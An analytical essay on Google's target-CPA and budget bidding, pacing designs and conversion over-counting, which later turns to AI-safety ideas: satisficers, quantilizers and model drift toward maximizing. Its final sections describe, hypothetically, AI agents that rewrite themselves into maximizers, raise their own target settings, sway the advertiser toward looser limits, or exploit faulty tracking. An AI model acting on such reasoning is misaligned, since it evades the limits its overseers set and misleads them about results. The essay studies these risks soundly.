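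Without a budget, a set point and a limit usually lead to the same purchases. *Auctions without commitment in the auto-bidding world* (2023) proves that the target always binds in its model of a target-CPA bidder with no budget. If H(b) is the number of purchases the bidder makes at a bid of b, and r is the reserve price, the best bid satisfies

H(b) × (b − T) = the integral of H(z) from z = r to z = b.

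The left side is how far the bidder would exceed its allowance if every purchase cost b. The right side is how much less it pays because most purchases are cheaper than b. When the two are equal, the average cost is exactly T.

A set point and a limit lead to different bidding when there are too few expensive conversions to bring the average up to the target. With a $15 target and no budget, a maximizer buys all five blocks at an average of $12.80. A strict set-point controller could reach $15 only by refusing some of the cheap conversions. Two statements from Marvin, taken together, make it unlikely that Google's bidder works this way. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Making Broader Smart Bidding Updates?* (2026) reports her reply to an advertiser who asked what would happen to a campaign that beats its target without being limited by budget. She said it would continue to behave as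 before. She also said that bidding would now be the same whether or not the budget limits a campaign.

They fit better with a maximizer that ignores the budget while a separate throttle keeps it out of some auctions to save money. Given only the $10 target, the bidder would buy blocks A to D for $4,000. The budget covers only 30% of that, so the throttle lets the bidder into a random 30% of the auctions. It again gets 30 conversions from each block, for $1,200. The bidder is maximizing conversions under the one limit it is given, but the whole system gets 80 fewer than the budget could buy.

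Critics suspect that Google's real aim is more spending. Maggie Humphrey, whose question prompted one of Marvin's replies, wrote that Google seemed to be sacrificing efficiency so that it could spend more "while calling it 'predictability'". But the idea that the software maximizes spending explains little. A bidder that maximized spending under the two limits would be indifferent between 200 conversions at $6 and 120 at $10, because both cost $1,200. Even without a budget, it could spend at most $4,000 at an average of $10 or less, on the same 400 conversions that a conversion maximizer buys.

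The suspicion is more plausible as an explanation of Google's motives. Advertisers who lose conversions may raise their budgets to get them back, and higher bids can raise the prices that rivals pay. Google would earn more in both cases, even if no campaign exceeded its budget and the software maximized only conversions.

### Combining a budget with a return target

Large platforms often have separate systems for budgets and return targets, because budget controls came first. *A Field Guide for Pacing Budget and ROS Constraints* (Balseiro, Bhawalkar and colleagues, 2023), written mostly by researchers at Google, compares ways to combine the two. ROS stands for return on spend, and for a bidder with a target CPA, the ROS constraint is the limit on average cost.

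Each control can produce a multiplier that the bidder applies to qT, the conversion probability q times the target T. Let λ and β be the shadow prices of the return limit and the budget, with each conversion valued at T dollars. The multiplier would be (1 + λ)/λ under the return control alone and 1/β under the budget control alone.

- **Sequential** pacing sets a bid for the return target and passes it to the budget system, which applies its own multiplier. The final multiplier is (1 + λ)/λ × 1/β.
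- **Minimum** pacing runs the two systems side by side and uses the smaller multiplier.
- **Dual-optimal** pacing combines both shadow prices in a single formula, (1 + λ)/(λ + β).

In the $1,200 example, the target alone allows a bid of $24 per expected conversion, a multiplier of 2.4, while the budget alone allows $12, a multiplier of 1.2. Minimum pacing therefore bids $12. Dual-optimal pacing settles on the same bid because, as Balseiro and colleagues show, the best multiplier is the smaller of the two. Sequential pacing would multiply 2.4 by 1.2 and bid $28.80, more than either the target or the budget allows.

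The sequential systems correct themselves as results come in, but they can work against each other. Suppose the budget is $10,000, so only the target should bind. When the average cost goes above $10, the return system lowers the bid. Spending then falls, and the budget system raises the bid again because money is left unspent. In the five-block campaign, this would push the bidder into block E and raise the average cost towards $12.80.

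The researchers simulated each design on 10,000 campaigns, using the campaigns' actual daily budgets and models fitted to data from a large advertising platform. They divided the day into 144 ten-minute periods and ran each campaign ten times. They compared the value each design achieved with the highest expected value a constant multiplier could achieve within both limits.

| Design | Campaigns within the return limit | Campaigns at most 20% over it | Total conversion value, relative to the benchmark |
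|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-optimal | 62% | 80% | 88% |
| Minimum | 49% | 80% | 94% |
| Sequential | 11% | 26% | 144% |

Sequential pacing collected more value than the benchmark only by breaking the return limit, often by a wide margin. More than a fifth of the campaigns using it spent over twice the value of their conversions. Minimum pacing did nearly as well as the dual-optimal design, even though its two systems exchange little information.

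These results support Google's complaint that budgets and targets can interact badly, but they don't support its solution. Both designs that performed well would leave the $1,200 campaign at an average of $6. With a single multiplier, a bidder can bring the average to the target or spread the budget over the whole period, but it can do both only by coincidence. To do both reliably, a system needs another control, such as the share of auctions it enters.

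### Limits that a bidder may break

In these simulations, a campaign had to stop bidding when its budget ran out, but the return limit was a soft constraint that it could exceed. Researchers who train bidders with machine learning often make the same choice. *Generative Auto-Bidding with Value-Guided Explorations* (Gao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) treats the target as a soft constraint because nobody can calculate a campaign's true CPA until the bidding is over. Its bidder won a track of the auto-bidding competition at NeurIPS 2024, a machine-learning conference.

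The usual scoring rule reduces the score of a bidder that exceeds its target:

score = N × min(1, (T/CPA)^γ).

N is the number of conversions, or their total value if they differ in value, and the exponent γ sets how severe the penalty is. *AuctionNet* (2024), the paper that introduced the simulated market used in the competition, says the exponent is typically 3. But *Constrained Auto-Bidding via Generative Response Modeling* (2026) presents the rule with an exponent of 2 as the official AuctionNet score, and *C2* (2026) calls 2 the standard configuration. Gao and colleagues also use 2, so it is the better-supported figure for the competition.

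A bidder that maximizes this score will sometimes exceed its target because doing so raises the score. Once the average cost per conversion is above T, the score with an exponent of 2 equals T²N³/S². One more conversion raises the score if it costs less than 1.5 times the current average. At an average of $10, the bidder should buy the next conversion if it costs less than $15, even if that moves the average further above the target. With an exponent of 3, the cut-off is $13.33.

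In the five-block campaign the next conversion costs $24, so with enough budget the bidder stops at 400 like any other constrained maximizer. If blocks D and E cost $13 and $14 per conversion instead, a hard limit of $10 on the average cost would allow 475 conversions. Buying all 500 would raise the average to $10.20. With an exponent of 2, those 500 would score 481, so the bidder would buy them all. With an exponent of 3, they would score 471, so it would stop at 475.

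The difference is larger when every conversion costs more than the target. If each one costs $12, a bidder with a hard $10 limit buys nothing. Under the soft rule with an exponent of 2, each conversion still adds about 0.69 to the score, so the bidder spends its entire budget.

The rule penalizes a bidder only for going over the target, so it doesn't create a set point. With a $1,200 budget, 200 conversions at $6 score 200, while 120 at $10 score 120. Wu and colleagues, who test their PRO-Bid system with the same rule, also count a campaign as successful whenever its CPA is at or below the target. For the 120 conversions to score higher, the rule would also have to penalize averages below the target. If an average of $6 multiplied the score by (6/10)², the 200 conversions would score 72.

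### Did low bids miss good customers?

Google has another argument for the change besides predictability. PPC Land describes a slide from a Google sales presentation that says the system lowers bids when the budget is tight, which makes conversions cheaper. The campaign then appears to beat its target "even while missing high quality demand".

The maximizer with $1,200 does miss blocks C and D. But to buy 30 conversions from each of them, it would have to give up 70 from block A and 70 from block B, so the advertiser would lose 140 conversions and gain 60 for the same money. That is worthwhile only if each expensive conversion is worth more than two and a third times as much as a cheap one.

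They might be, for example if rivals bid more for customers who spend more. But a target-CPA bidder counts every conversion equally, so it can't determine whether the exchange is worthwhile. Target ROAS is designed to do that. A target-ROAS bidder with a tight budget already buys the conversions with the most value per dollar, so it misses good demand only if the advertiser reports wrong or incomplete values.

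Kirk Williams, an advertising consultant, asked whether Google was building the system "to literally choose to be dumber" when the budget is tight. Mike Ryan of Smarter Ecommerce (smec), an Austrian company that manages retail advertising, defended the change. He argued that the old bidder had been too conservative and kept to the safest auctions instead of exploring others that would also meet the target. Exploration can help when predictions are poor, because a bidder can't learn the value of auctions it never enters. But a bidder that learned where the good conversions were would use that knowledge to lower its average cost again, and Google does not promise that.

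Other advertisers objected to the assumption that they could spend more. Julie Friedman Bacchini complained that each part of Google's documentation in effect ends with advice to increase the budget, and said this advice reflects a misunderstanding of why campaigns have limited budgets. Craig Graham, who works with retail and healthcare brands, saw value in bringing results closer to the target. His view makes sense if the target is the price an advertiser wants to pay, but an advertiser who sets it at the most they would tolerate loses by paying that much. Marvin herself told Finn that advertisers use targets to signal, among other things, the maximum they are willing to spend.

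### Results after the rollout

The available measurements come from companies that manage or analyse advertising, and none is a randomized experiment. *Budget-limited campaigns lost their 20% ROAS surplus in 3 weeks, smec finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the median budget-limited campaign in smec's data had been about 20% above its ROAS target, and that nearly all of that surplus was gone three weeks later. If a campaign's spending and target stayed the same, that loss would reduce its conversion value by about a sixth.

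The gap would also have closed if advertisers had raised their ROAS targets to match recent results, as Google advised. Click prices help separate the two explanations, because changing a target to match current performance shouldn't make clicks more expensive. Ryan's charts, reproduced in Schwartz's *Data On Google Ads August 17 Bidding Update* (2026), show that the median cost per click rose in budget-limited campaigns after the change. Ryan also concluded that many cheap clicks had become available to other campaigns. This matches the $1,200 example, where a bidder that enters only 30% of the auctions leaves most of blocks A and B to its rivals.

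Google tells advertisers whether their ads missed impressions because they ranked too low in the auction or because the budget ran out. According to Ryan, low rank had been the main cause in most budget-limited campaigns, and this began to reverse after the change. Higher bids with throttling would have this effect, but so would a set-point controller that raised its bids and ran out of money early.

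An agency's figures point the other way. Amsive's *Google Changed the Rules on tCPA and tROAS* (2026) compared 17–23 August with the three preceding weeks across hundreds of campaigns. Its budget-limited campaigns paid more for fewer clicks, as in smec's data, but they lost more impressions to low rank and fewer to the budget. Across all the Search campaigns in the comparison, CPA rose 21%, mostly because fewer clicks converted. CPA also rose in campaigns that weren't limited by budget, which Google says it didn't change, so the new bidding rule may not be the only cause. Results for Search campaigns with a target CPA changed little.

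Amsive's figures cover one week during the rollout, and some sales from that week's clicks may not yet have been recorded. Ryan's charts cover about four weeks, so they are better evidence of where impressions were lost, though they include only campaigns that smec can see.

A more direct test would be to take similar budget-limited campaigns with $10 targets and raise the target to $12 in a random half. If the target is only a limit, both halves should get the same number of conversions. If it is a value to hit, the half with the $12 target should get about a sixth fewer.

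## Whether the bidder has bounded ambition

An agent has bounded ambition if it pursues its goal, or uses resources for it, only up to some level even when more is available. The target-CPA bidder may look like such an agent because, in the five-block campaign, it stops at 400 conversions and leaves $6,000 of its budget unspent. The term can refer to any of four limits, and the bidder doesn't have all of them.

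### Four kinds of limit

| What is limited | $10 target, no budget | $10 target with a budget |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the goal has value | No limit | No limit |
| Resources used | No fixed limit, since spending grows with the market | Spending stays within the budget for each period |
| Effort spent on search | The target sets no limit | Neither setting sets a limit |
| Loosening its own limits | It can't change the target, but errors in counting conversions can loosen it | The same, though miscounting can't loosen the budget |

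Unlike a capped bidder that needs only 150 conversions, this bidder has no limit on its goal, because every conversion raises its score by the same amount. Google's August 2026 change didn't add a limit, because a campaign held at its target still gets more conversions when its budget grows.

A budget limits resources only within each period. At $100 a day, a campaign can spend $36,500 a year, and it continues until someone stops it.

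Neither setting determines when the software stops looking for a better bid. Engineers limit the search separately, for example by giving the software only a few minutes to update its multiplier. For some systems, an instruction to economize may not be enough. *SimulCost* (2026) examined how language models tuned physics simulations. Some models found settings that worked but kept looking for an optimum, even though they had been told that every attempt added to the cost. Others stopped too early and missed more efficient settings.

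Satisficing doesn't guarantee a short search either. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) studies a learning rule that values an action by multiplying its share of past trials by its surplus or shortfall against an aspiration level. Suppose two ads convert 4% and 6% of clicks, and the learner always picks the ad with the higher value. If the aspiration level is 5%, the learner can settle on the better ad. If it is 10%, both ads fall short, and using either one more often makes its value more negative. The learner therefore keeps switching, and in the long run gives the worse ad about 40% of the trials. The paper likewise finds that exploration doesn't settle when the level is too high.

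### Why AI safety researchers wanted limited agents

Interest in bounded ambition comes partly from worries about expected utility maximizers, agents that always choose the action with the highest average score over its possible outcomes. If the score leaves out something people care about, the best-scoring action may be harmful. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary of work by its researcher Jessica Taylor, describes an agent that makes money on the stock market without regard to whether it causes a crash. Another agent, asked to reduce cancer rates, might do so by spreading a different fatal illness. More resources would also help with many goals, which could give a very capable agent a reason to seize them.

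The hope was that an agent looking for a good strategy instead of the best one would be less likely to choose an extreme one. MIRI acknowledged that this would reduce the benefits of such systems as well as the risks.

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* proposes a different limit, training AI systems to value each additional unit of resources less than the last. Such a system would choose $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. An AI that valued resources linearly and had a 50% chance of taking over the universe would want more than half the universe to cooperate, while a sufficiently risk-averse one might accept about 10 cents a day. Forethought doesn't expect this to work on an AI almost certain to succeed in a rebellion.

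The target-CPA bidder lacks this kind of limit too. If two purchases cost the same, it chooses an even chance of 100 conversions or none over a certain 40, because the expected number of conversions from the gamble is 50.

### Armstrong's argument that satisficers become maximizers

Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argued that making an agent a satisficer may not make it safe. His argument concerns an agent that can rewrite its own program. It has four premises:

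1. The satisficer accepts any action whose expected utility reaches a set level. If utility equals the number of paperclips and the level is 9, a 90% chance of ten paperclips is enough.
2. An agent that maximizes the same utility achieves at least as much of it, on average, as an otherwise identical satisficer, because the satisficer sometimes makes a worse choice.
3. If the satisficer has a plan that would reach its level, a maximizer could use the same plan and would also reach it.
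4. Rewriting itself may be easier for the satisficer than working through a complicated plan.

Becoming a maximizer is therefore an acceptable way for a satisficer to reach its level, and sometimes the easiest. Armstrong concludes that we should treat satisficers as no less dangerous than maximizers unless their programming reliably prevents them from becoming maximizers. He makes an exception to the second premise when others punish an agent for being a maximizer. One commenter similarly suggested that a satisficer might make modest demands to avoid provoking opposition.

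The premises imply that the satisficer may become a maximizer, but not that it prefers to. Several commenters pointed out that an agent already above its level has no reason to change, and that the definition doesn't specify how it chooses between two acceptable actions. These objections weaken the case for the word "want" in the title. They are less reassuring about safety, because an agent with no preference among acceptable actions has no reason to avoid the dangerous ones. A satisficer could also build a maximizing helper that keeps working after the satisficer itself has stopped.

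The commenter BruceyB found a case where a satisficer does have a reason to become a maximizer. Sally, whose level is 9 paperclips, enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, she can take 9 or turn them down and get 10. As a satisficer she would take the 9, so before the toss she expects 8.5, which is below her level. As a maximizer she would hold out for the 10, which raises her expectation to 9 and meets it. Another commenter replied that Sally could instead choose a complete strategy in advance, including turning down the 9. Armstrong took this to mean that a satisficer that plans this way would often behave like a maximizer anyway.

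Others objected that the level belongs inside the utility function. If utility stops rising at 9 paperclips, Sally gains nothing from a tenth and has no reason to rewrite herself. If utility falls to zero above 11, she has a reason not to rewrite herself. Armstrong answered that the first agent is already a maximizer with a bounded utility function, and that the remaining disagreement was about words. He is right that the two sides agree on what each agent would do, but the design still matters because an agent that loses utility by overshooting has a reason to avoid excess, and the original satisficer does not.

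The argument makes little difference for a target-CPA bidder, which already maximizes conversions. It applies better to a bidder whose only requirements are at least 250 conversions and an average cost of at most $10. That bidder could buy 250 conversions for $1,800, or it could hand the campaign to an ordinary target-CPA bidder, which would buy 400 for $4,000. Both options meet its requirements, and its instructions give it no reason to avoid spending the extra $2,200.

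This does not show that real systems make such a change. In *What concrete mechanisms could lead to AI models having open-ended goals* (2026), Jemal Young considered training on open-ended tasks and rewards that accumulate without an end point more plausible routes to open-ended goals. In the discussion, Young objected that the idea of a model becoming a maximizer to reduce uncertainty "isn't empirically grounded, so far".

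### A capped goal and the pursuit of certainty

An agent whose utility is capped at ten paperclips gains nothing from an eleventh, but it may still gain from being more certain that it has ten. Armstrong imagines such an agent counting its paperclips "obsessively".

The cap can apply to the expected result or to each possible result before averaging. One commenter compared the two as min(E[N], 9) and E[min(N, 9)], where N is the number of paperclips made. A 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips has an expected value of 10, so it earns the full score of 9 under the first formula but almost nothing under the second. An agent maximizing the second formula would therefore reject such gambles, but it would still gain from extra certainty.

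For the driving school with 150 places, a 98% chance of filling them costs $1,008 instead of $800. If the bidder must buy all its clicks in advance, a 99.9% chance takes about 190 expected conversions and costs $1,120. Each extra click makes a shortfall a little less likely, but no finite number of clicks guarantees that the places fill.

A bidder that maximizes E[min(N, 150)] under a $10 limit on expected cost per expected conversion would buy all 400 expected conversions. Even the last hundred raise its score very slightly, so the rule that favours the cheaper purchase in a tie never applies. The capped bidder therefore spends the same $4,000 as the target-CPA bidder.

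Waiting for sign-ups to arrive would avoid most of this expense. But if some sign-ups might be false or later cancelled, the bidder again gains from buying a few more. A ceiling on sign-ups doesn't prevent these extra purchases, but an engineer could do so by adding a small penalty for each dollar spent, or by accepting a 98% chance of success as sufficient.

### Quantilizers

Taylor's quantilizer limits optimization itself. It starts from a base distribution γ, such as the probability that a person would take each available action. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the best fraction q, in proportion to γ, so a 0.1-quantilizer chooses from the top 10%. The definition in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) divides the remaining probability among actions tied at the cut-off, also in proportion to γ.

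Suppose an advertising agency has a record of 100 bid settings that its staff have used equally often. One setting has the highest predicted score because it exploits a fault in conversion tracking, but it would bring no genuine conversions and waste $5,000. The nine settings with the next-highest scores would each bring 390 genuine conversions, and the average over all 100 is 250.

| How the agency chooses | Chance of the faulty setting | Expected waste | Expected genuine conversions |
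|---|---|---|---|
| At random from all 100 | 1% | $50 | 250 |
| At random from the top 10 | 10% | $500 | 351 |
| The highest predicted score | 100% | $5,000 | 0 |

The quantilizer can't make any action more than 1/q times as likely as it was under γ, so it can't raise the expected value of any non-negative harm by more than that factor. According to MIRI, Taylor proved that the limit is 10 times for a 0.1-quantilizer and 100 times for a 0.01-quantilizer. In the example, the 0.01-quantilizer always picks the faulty setting, just like a maximizer.

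This also gives Taylor an answer to the worry that a satisficer might build a maximizer. A quantilizer may rate building one as highly effective, but it will rarely do so if people almost never would.

A quantilizer's protection depends on its base distribution, γ. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking an apple from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, and raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. Taylor also found that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results, and when the quantilizer makes repeated choices. If harm requires a particular pair of choices, a 0.1-quantilizer that makes each choice separately can make that pair 100 times as likely as it is under γ. Autobidders also make repeated choices, 144 a day if they change their multiplier every ten minutes.

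Researchers at Google DeepMind are sceptical of limiting how strongly an agent optimizes. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), they expect a significant loss of performance, because the limit restricts planning everywhere, even where planning is harmless. Forethought considers the training of quantilizers an unsolved problem.

The target-CPA bidder doesn't quantilize, so it favors a setting that exploits a tracking fault, just as any other maximizer does.

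### Do language models drift into maximizing?

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models can hold a quantity near a target. The model plays an agent that decides how much to eat at each of 100 steps, while random changes push a bodily measure up or down. It earns one point for each unit it eats. If the measure is more than 10 units from its target, the model loses 10 points for each unit of that distance. The model sees each reward and penalty separately, with no total.

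Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini largely succeeded when they had one measure to control, but with two independent measures, both models repeatedly drove one far above its target, often after a period of sensible choices. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept consuming more for one measure, and that measure ended almost 11,000 units above its target of 100. At step 99, the model earned 325 points for consumption and received a penalty of about 110,000.

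That behaviour doesn't successfully maximize the stated rewards. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that models may fall back on maximizing a single quantity, or may simply copy their own recent actions. They describe the behaviour but don't claim to know the mechanism.

In another task, the models divided ten units per step between two goods, and the reward for each additional unit fell as the total grew. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku put everything into one good from step 11 on and finished with 1,076 units of it and 154 of the other. An explicit hint to balance the goods improved results but did not eliminate the failures, so telling a model that returns diminish is evidently not enough to make it act accordingly.

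The experiment is good evidence that this can happen, but weak evidence of how often it does. It used two small models from 2024, with ten runs per task for each model, and the paper shows selected failures without reporting overall rates. The finding matters most for systems such as Kuaishou's, in which a language model sets the bounds on bids. A bidder that applies a fixed formula doesn't copy its recent actions in this way.

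### A binding limit and a faulty count

While the $10 target binds, an extra dollar of allowance would let the bidder win another 1/14 of a conversion. A general maximizer that could loosen its own limit would therefore have a reason to do so.

The bidder can gain allowance without changing the target if it counts conversions that ads didn't cause. Suppose 100 customers would have bought anyway, but the system credits their purchases to ads that cost $1 per sale. Each of these conversions adds $10 to the allowance and uses $1, so together they free $900, which pays for about 64 conversions from block E.

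The bidder now reports about 564 conversions for $5,643, an average of $10. The ads brought only 464 of them, at an average of $12.15. By the bidder's formula, each purchase that would have happened anyway is worth 1 + 9/14, or about 1.64 conversions, because it counts as one itself and the allowance it frees is worth the rest. Counting these purchases raises the bidder's total even if the bidder can't detect the error.

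An advertiser who knew the size of the error could lower the target to $8.20. The bidder would then count 500 conversions for $4,100, and 400 of them would be genuine additions. A binding budget also limits the damage, because miscounting doesn't increase the budget. With a budget of $2,400, the false conversions use up $100 and reduce the genuine ones from 300 to about 292.

Many bidding systems reward this kind of error. *A Real-World Implementation of Unbiased Lift-based Bidding System* (2022) gives an example with two customers. Customer A's probability of buying is 0.8 with the ad and 0.7 without it, while customer B's is 0.2 with the ad and 0 without it. A bidder paying $24 per expected conversion would offer $19.20 to reach A and $4.80 to reach B, although the ad raises B's probability of buying by twice as much. A lift-based bidder, which pays for the change in probability, would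 offer $2.40 for A and $4.80 for B.

A faulty measure can make better bidding look worse. *Display Advertising with Real-Time Bidding (RTB) and Behavioural Targeting* (2016), a survey, describes a comparison in which lift-based bidding brought the advertiser more conversions than the usual strategy. The usual strategy was still credited with more conversions, because the system credited each sale to the last ad the customer had seen.

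The best-known measurement of such over-counting comes from large field experiments on eBay's search ads, reported in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015). Returns were a fraction of what non-experimental estimates had suggested, because people who click on search ads are often already planning to buy. Ads on searches for brand names had no measurable short-term benefit. The experiments are more than a decade old and concern a famous company, so they don't show how large the error is for a typical advertiser today.

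*Attributed, But Not Incremental* (2026) described a system that uses experiments to correct the number of new users credited to ads. After teams moved money in response to the corrected figures, the share of credited users who would have come anyway fell by about 15 percentage points. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed to the drop.

### What the bidder can do about its limits

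A positive shadow price describes how the best result would change if someone else changed the target. It doesn't by itself mean that the bidder wants to change the target. In the diet problem, each nutritional requirement also has a shadow price, but the method that solves the problem can't change the requirements. Similarly, a bidder whose only actions are bids can calculate that a higher target would bring more conversions, but it can't change the target the advertiser entered.

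If a more capable bidder could edit its settings, its behaviour would depend on what the cost condition refers to. If the condition is an average of at most $10, the bidder would gain nothing by changing the setting to $12, because an $11 average would still be unacceptable. If the condition is an average no higher than whatever number is in the settings, the bidder would do best to raise that number to at least $12.80 and buy all 500 conversions.

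A bidder might also influence the advertiser, for example by making early results look so good that she raises the target next month. Whether it learns to do this depends partly on how engineers train it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* discusses myopic training, which ignores outcomes beyond a set time. A bidder trained only on each month's conversions, at that month's target, isn't rewarded if she later sets a more generous target.

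Restricting the bidder's actions protects the target setting but doesn't correct the faulty count. The bidder can still use ordinary bids to reach customers who would have bought anyway, so it can meet the target without achieving what the advertiser meant by it.

### Whose ambition?

The bidder is only one of three agents involved. Liaw and Zhu's field, which studies whether advertisers have reason to misreport their targets, treats the advertiser and the software that bids for her as separate players. The driving school has enough at 150 pupils, but its target-CPA bidder has no such limit. A growing retailer may have the opposite arrangement, with a bidder that keeps to a fixed daily budget and an owner who raises that budget after every good month.

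Unlike the bidder, the advertiser can also change the target. The shadow price is a reason for her to act, because she can use it to decide whether a looser target is worth the money.

The platform has its own interest in her decision, since it earns from what she spends. It also designs the bidder and may help decide which sales count as conversions. *Lift-Based Bidding in Ad Selection* (2015) analysed a related conflict at companies that buy ads for others and receive a fixed payment for each credited sale. Such a company does best by bidding

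payment × probability of a sale × probability of receiving credit for it,

whether or not the ad caused the sale. The paper showed that these companies may resist lift-based bidding because it raises their cost per credited sale.

A search platform that charges for clicks has a different contract, but it can also gain from over-counting conversions. In the five-block example, the 100 false conversions raise its revenue from $4,000 to $5,643, while the reported average cost per conversion stays at the advertiser's $10 target.
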